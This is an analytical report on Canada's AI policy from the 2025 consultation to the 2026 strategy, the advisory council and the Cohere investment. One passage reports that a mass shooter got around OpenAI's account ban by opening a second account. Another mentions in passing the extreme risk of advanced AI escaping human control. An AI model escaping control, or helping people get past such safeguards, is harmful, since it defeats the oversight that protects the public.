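ISED staff built an AI system to sort the answers into themes, using four language models made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People checked samples at several stages. The department aimed to put at least 90% of answers in the right category, which would leave up to about 6,500 in the wrong one. That would matter little for broad themes if the errors were random. But the summary doesn't give the number of people who held each view, and BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED did not explain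 how it judged success.

Geist's main criticism was that the summary presented the experts' competing arguments as a consensus. The experts had blamed slow procurement and late funding decisions for some of Canada's weakness, but the summary left this out. Geist used two AI models for his own comparison, so it is open to the same doubts as ISED's. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who looked through some of the reports, reached the compatible conclusion that the members often agreed on what was wrong but disagreed on how to fix it.

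Scassa noticed a different gap. The account of the public's answers repeatedly mentions calls for "strict regulation" and "meaningful regulation", but the conclusion refers to certification standards, audits and AI literacy, which amount largely to self-regulation without a legal framework. Outsiders could make these criticisms because ISED had published the survey data and every task force report, for which Scassa gave it credit.

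### Missed dates and the turn to safety

By then the strategy was late. On 3 December 2025, Solomon told a parliamentary committee that it would come "in the new year". He didn't explain the delay at the time, but later cited the volume of submissions. At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder said that, according to expert witnesses, "nothing" in the 2017 strategy had been implemented. That was an exaggeration, given the three institutes. She also demanded a plan to commercialise Canadian research and keep the returns in Canada, which matched what many task force members had written.

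Solomon's next target for releasing the strategy was the first quarter of 2026. On 31 March he said it was "ready to go" but other issues and parliamentary business had delayed it (Hemmadi, 2026, *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events*).

Meanwhile, public debate had shifted towards safety. In January, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women without their consent. On 10 February, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Ten days later, it emerged that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after its monitoring systems flagged it, but had not told the police. The company said it had seen no credible or imminent plan, according to rdnewsNOW's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).

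Solomon called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers questioned them. OpenAI then disclosed that the shooter had evaded the ban with a second account, as CP24 (2026) reported. It also said it would have alerted the police if the safeguards it was now introducing had been in place. Solomon had no obvious way to hold the company to its promises, a weakness several experts raised with Global News. The lapsed AI act might not have helped much, since its record-keeping and monitoring requirements did not include a duty to warn the police.

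OpenAI's conduct was very probably one cause of the shift. It prompted a meeting attended by four ministers, and when reporters asked Solomon that month whether he still worried about over-indexing on regulation, he talked about balancing innovation with "keeping Canadians safe". Many Canadians were already uneasy about AI, but Tumbler Ridge connected that unease to a specific Canadian case and company. In a June 2025 Ipsos survey, two-thirds of Canadians were nervous about products that use AI and only 31% were excited. In September 2025, Solomon promised protections against deepfakes.

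Karadeglija (2026) observed in *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* that Canada's foreign policy also pushed the country toward regulation, because the middle powers it was courting favoured regulation more than the United States did.

People in the field disagreed about how much harm the delay did. The research institutes kept hiring and grants continued, but Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, an organisation that funds AI adoption by businesses, said that companies needed a strong signal from government and were "still waiting" for it.

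On 4 May, Solomon gave another reason for the delay. He said that the effects of AI had changed since the autumn and that he was still consulting, most recently with labour leaders, environmentalists and young people. Karadeglija (2026), in *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*, reported his assurance that the strategy would address the labour market. The continued consultation fits poorly with the claim five weeks earlier that the strategy was "ready to go", but it included groups that the task force had largely left out. By then, the government's spring economic statement had promised "pro-worker, industrial AI technologies", language much closer to Carney's in 2018 than to Solomon's first speech. On 27 May, Carney told reporters that the strategy would come out the following week.

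## The national strategy, the advisory council and the Cohere investment, June to December 2026

Carney launched the national AI strategy, AI for All, at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026, about five months after the government's original deadline. He chose a hospital because the strategy's first large project is a C$200 million programme to improve health care. In his speech, published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he asked whether AI would "improve the lives of all Canadians or benefit only a few".

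He organised his answer under three principles: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), the 50-page document behind the speech, argues that Canadians will use AI only if they trust it, and that wider use will benefit them only if it brings new opportunities and runs on infrastructure that Canada controls.

### What the targets rest on

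The government wants C$200 billion of extra growth, up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031, and 60% of businesses using AI by 2034. Carney rounded the 60% up to "nearly two thirds".

The adoption target has the firmest baseline. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to by mid-2026. Reaching 60% by 2034 would take an increase of more than five percentage points a year, about twice what firms were planning. Only about 8% of small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany. Of the businesses without AI, 78% told Statistics Canada they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide.

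The 2034 goal refers to businesses that have "adopted AI tools", and nearly half of small-business owners have already experimented with generative AI. If the government defines adoption loosely enough to count a firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails, Canada is much closer to the 60% target than the 12% figure suggests.

The strategy equates its growth target of nearly C$200 billion with a 3% increase in GDP, but 3% of Canada's economy is only about C$100 billion a year. The larger sum is probably a total over several years, though the government does not give a period. The government also forecasts that wider use of AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that adds up to 1.5% to 5.6%, so Canada could gain the 3% without the strategy.

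The government does not explain how it calculated the jobs figure. The strategy says "up to 250,000" in one place and "over 250,000" in another, and Carney said only that the growth "could lead to" that many. The figure also leaves out the jobs AI will destroy, so an employer that hires 50 AI specialists and lays off 200 clerks adds 50 to the total. The figure of 15 million jobs in Carney's 2016 lecture had the opposite omission, leaving out the jobs that technology would create.

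The Varsity (2026), a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, pointed out that the government expects the new jobs to come from AI adoption, which can also displace workers, and that it had made no formal projection of job losses. According to HCAMag's *Ottawa won't say how many jobs AI will destroy*, the government pointed instead to a Statistics Canada programme that will spend C$25 million over six years measuring AI's effects. The government could have made a rough estimate from Statistics Canada research published in January 2026, which found that AI could transform the jobs of about 60% of the workforce and was likely to compete with the worker in about half of those cases. A forecast of losses based on exposure would be unreliable, but the forecast of gains that the government published is also unreliable.

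### The money, and "build, partner, buy"

Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the spending at more than C$2 billion, including measures that the government had already announced. These are the main sums:

| Principle | Measure | C$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
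| Opportunity | Regional AI Initiative, which helps firms adopt and sell AI | 500 |
| Opportunity | LIFT, financing for smaller firms from the federal Business Development Bank | 500 |
| Opportunity | First "AI mission", in health care | 200 |
| Sovereignty | Compute Access Fund, cheaper Canadian compute for smaller firms | 700 |
| Sovereignty | Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy shares in AI companies | 500 |
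| Sovereignty | The three research institutes and their researchers | nearly 350 |

The Safety Institute gets a tenth of what the government set aside for the Tech Growth Fund. That comparison slightly understates the role of the trust principle, since much of it consists of new laws, which cost less than data centres. The strategy also includes a public supercomputer, due by 2031, and free AI training for all Canadians.

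Carney's rule for sovereignty is "build, partner, buy". When the government needs a cloud service, for example, it should first look for a Canadian supplier. If none can do the job, it should work with allies such as Germany. Carney said it would buy from abroad "only after exhausting all of these options". The written strategy is less strict and allows partnering or buying "when appropriate".

The strategy's own figures suggest that Canada will depend on foreign suppliers for years, despite Carney's promise that Canadians would be "masters in our own house". The government expects commercial users to need about 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and large foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. The sovereign data centres it was negotiating would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15% of that need. Nearly all the advanced chips in them would still come from abroad.

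### The risks Carney named

Carney told the hospital audience that deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and AI-generated disinformation were spreading, and that Canadians' privacy was under threat. He spent longer on the risks of depending on foreign companies. He said that they could obtain Canadian data and tilt the market against Canadian firms, and that Canada would have no leverage to push back. He added that AI could be "weaponised against us", as payment systems and supply chains had been. ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) led with that warning and connected it to his Davos speech.

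He did not discuss job losses or extreme risks, such as advanced AI escaping human control. His written statements on the advisory council and on Cohere that October did not mention extreme risks either. The strategy touches on the subject, reporting that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it treats this mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The government promises to work with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. It also praises LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop systems that are safe by design.

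### What displaced workers get

The strategy is slightly franker about the risks to jobs than Carney's speech was. Solomon wrote in the foreword that AI raises "hard questions about job security", and a later chart lists shrinking entry-level roles as a problem.

The government promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people. Half would come through student work placements and Canada Summer Jobs, 35,000 through other programmes such as Skills for Success, and 10,000 through Mitacs, which places researchers in companies. Many of these are likely to be temporary. A summer job can give a student some first work experience, but it does not replace a junior post that an employer has stopped offering.

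The strategy's promises to established workers are vaguer. The government will "assess" the mid-career training available and expand programmes led by employers. It will also set up alliances of employers, unions and colleges to identify missing skills, and improve job matching on the federal Job Bank. The strategy has no income support for people while they retrain and no new duties for employers who replace staff. Relying on employers to lead the training is a particular weakness, because people who have lost their jobs have no employer to train them.

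According to HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, CUPE and other labour groups wanted employers to retrain the workers they displaced and to notify unions before introducing AI. They also wanted to bar publicly funded companies from cutting jobs. The government adopted none of this. That is partly excusable because the provinces regulate most workplaces, and Ottawa could impose such duties directly only on federally regulated industries such as banking and telecoms. But the government also chose not to attach conditions to its own grants and loans, which it had the power to do.

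Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, called the strategy "heavy on hype". In *Canada's AI Gamble Faces A Worker Backlash* (Phan Nay, 2026), he objected that it would greatly increase AI adoption with "no concern" for workers, especially the young, whose careers were already vanishing. Taleeb Noormohamed, Solomon's parliamentary secretary, replied by pointing to the 90,000 placements and said AI should give workers tools to do their jobs better. Solomon called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy" on television and conceded that AI can be "disruptive", according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada unveils a national AI strategy promising 250,000 jobs*.

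Lewis overstated his case, since the placements show some concern for young workers and the Canadian employment figures do not show careers vanishing on a large scale. But he was right that the government had set a target for adoption without working out how meeting it would affect employment. Noormohamed's reply described how AI would help people who have jobs, which did not answer Lewis's question about people who lose them.

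### Thin safety measures and two bills

Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details". Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, also found little on how the government would protect Canadians from harm. The Tyee, a British Columbia news site, asked Noormohamed why the investments were coming before the rules. He answered that the government was not doing everything "tomorrow in one shot" and that the rules had to be adaptable.

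The government soon supplied some of the missing detail, introducing a privacy bill and an online-safety bill before Parliament's summer break (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

The government introduced the privacy bill on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for handling children's data and let people ask companies to delete their information, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026).

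The online-safety bill, C-34, would ban children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The House of Commons debated it in October, when young people were among those asking for a stronger bill (Griffin, 2026, *'Waiting too long'*). It then went to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November.

Government MPs described C-34 as a system in which platforms could earn exemptions from the ban. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that the bill would impose the ban first and grant exemptions later, if at all. The bill sets no criteria for an exemption and no timeline, and it relies on a Digital Safety Commission that does not yet exist. A Conservative MP cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. In the meantime, millions of adults would have to prove their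 age to keep their accounts. This is a more serious problem than a vague strategy document, because Parliament would pass the ban before anyone had written the rules for exempting platforms.

Much of what the strategy offers in place of the lapsed AI act is voluntary, such as a certification label for trustworthy products. In the strategy, the government recognises that AI will make important decisions about hiring and lending, but proposes no specific duties for employers who use AI to choose whom to hire or dismiss.

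### The National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On 2 October, Carney announced a council to advise him on how AI for All should develop. Its remit, set out in *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), includes faster AI adoption, national champions and sovereign infrastructure, as well as making AI safer and protecting democracy. Ministers remain responsible for decisions. A small team supports the council from the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

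The thirteen members include Bengio, the economist Ajay Agrawal and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. The others include the computer scientist Sanja Fidler and the venture capitalist Jordan Jacobs, as well as a former national security adviser, a former banker and an adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey. Another member, Senator Thomas Pitfield, used to be Carney's principal secretary.

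Carney's office told The Canadian Press that he will "play an active role in setting the council's agenda", especially where departments' responsibilities overlap (*Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, 2026). This is a sensible use of the council, because several ministers share responsibility for AI and only the prime minister can settle disputes among them. But his role is harder to reconcile with the promise of "independent" advice, since he picked the members and will help decide what they discuss.

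The membership also shows which subjects are likely to get attention. Bengio and Hadfield can raise extreme risks with Carney directly, even if he left them out of his speeches. No member comes from a trade union. This is at least the government's fourth AI advisory council, and the government had already appointed a separate group on AI and labour. The labour experts are therefore outside the group whose agenda the prime minister helps to set.

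### The stake in Cohere

On 29 October, Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019. Cohere makes language models for businesses and governments, which can run them on their own systems to keep control of sensitive data. The investment is probably Ottawa's largest ever in the shares of a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

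The federal government already had ties to Cohere. In December 2024, Trudeau's government promised the company up to C$240 million for computing capacity, and in August 2025 Carney's government signed an agreement to explore uses for its technology in the public service. A year before the investment, Joly said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." The strategy later presented the company as proof that Canada could compete at the frontier of AI.

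Under the deal, the government will pay in stages, with regular reporting on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists them:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
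- research partnerships in Canada, and openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The 1,000 jobs are a minor part of the case for the deal, since they are 0.4% of the 250,000 the government hopes for. The promise to remain Canadian matters more because Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. When Cohere announced the merger in April, it said the combined business would be "anchored in" both countries, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). By late October the purchase was in its "final steps", according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026).

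The German company Schwarz Group, a major investor in Aleph Alpha, is leading the funding round that Ottawa joined. The round is meant to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and its other investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia. The full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of Cohere if that valuation includes the new money, and about 3.7% if it does not. Carney said that "all Canadians will have a share in that success". If Cohere doubled in value, the government's stake would gain about C$40 for each Canadian.

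A stake of that size would not normally give Ottawa control, so the promises depend on the contract. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or if the company broke its commitments. The government says that paying in stages will hold Cohere accountable, but it has not said which missed targets would stop a payment, and it will have nothing left to withhold after the last instalment.

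### Should governments pick winners?

Adam Chambers, another Conservative MP, asked why Cohere needed public money. He argued that if the terms were good for investors, Canada's large pension funds and other private investors should have been willing to provide the money. Private investors were due to put in about C$5.4 billion of the C$7 billion, so a shortage of capital is a weak justification for the government's share.

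Ministers' better argument is that promising companies leave Canada. Nearly 70% of startups led by Canadians end up with headquarters abroad, according to the strategy. Solomon says it is his job to give AI companies reasons to stay, and Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, mentions the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent as recent losses. A private investor gains nothing from keeping a headquarters in Toronto if the company would be worth more in California, so a government that values the headquarters may have to pay for it. On this view, Ottawa is buying Cohere's commitment to stay as well as its shares. That makes the secrecy harder to defend, since nobody outside the deal can tell how binding the commitment is.

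BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* (2026) reported that François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere a "poster child" for public investment. He defended the investment by arguing that other countries back their own champions and that scale matters in strategic industries. Jim Balsillie, who used to run the company behind the BlackBerry phone, argued that the Cohere deal undermines the case for strategic investment by government.

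Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that proposes economic policies, raised a different problem, saying Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". If the AI Safety Institute found a serious flaw in one of Cohere's models, publishing the finding would reduce the value of the government's investment and embarrass one of its suppliers. The institute might publish anyway, but the government would have a reason to prefer that it did not.

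The same conflict is likely to arise with other companies. Solomon has said Cohere will not be the last such investment. The Tech Growth Fund will take stakes in small and medium-sized firms, and the government also plans a C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund that can buy into Canadian companies.
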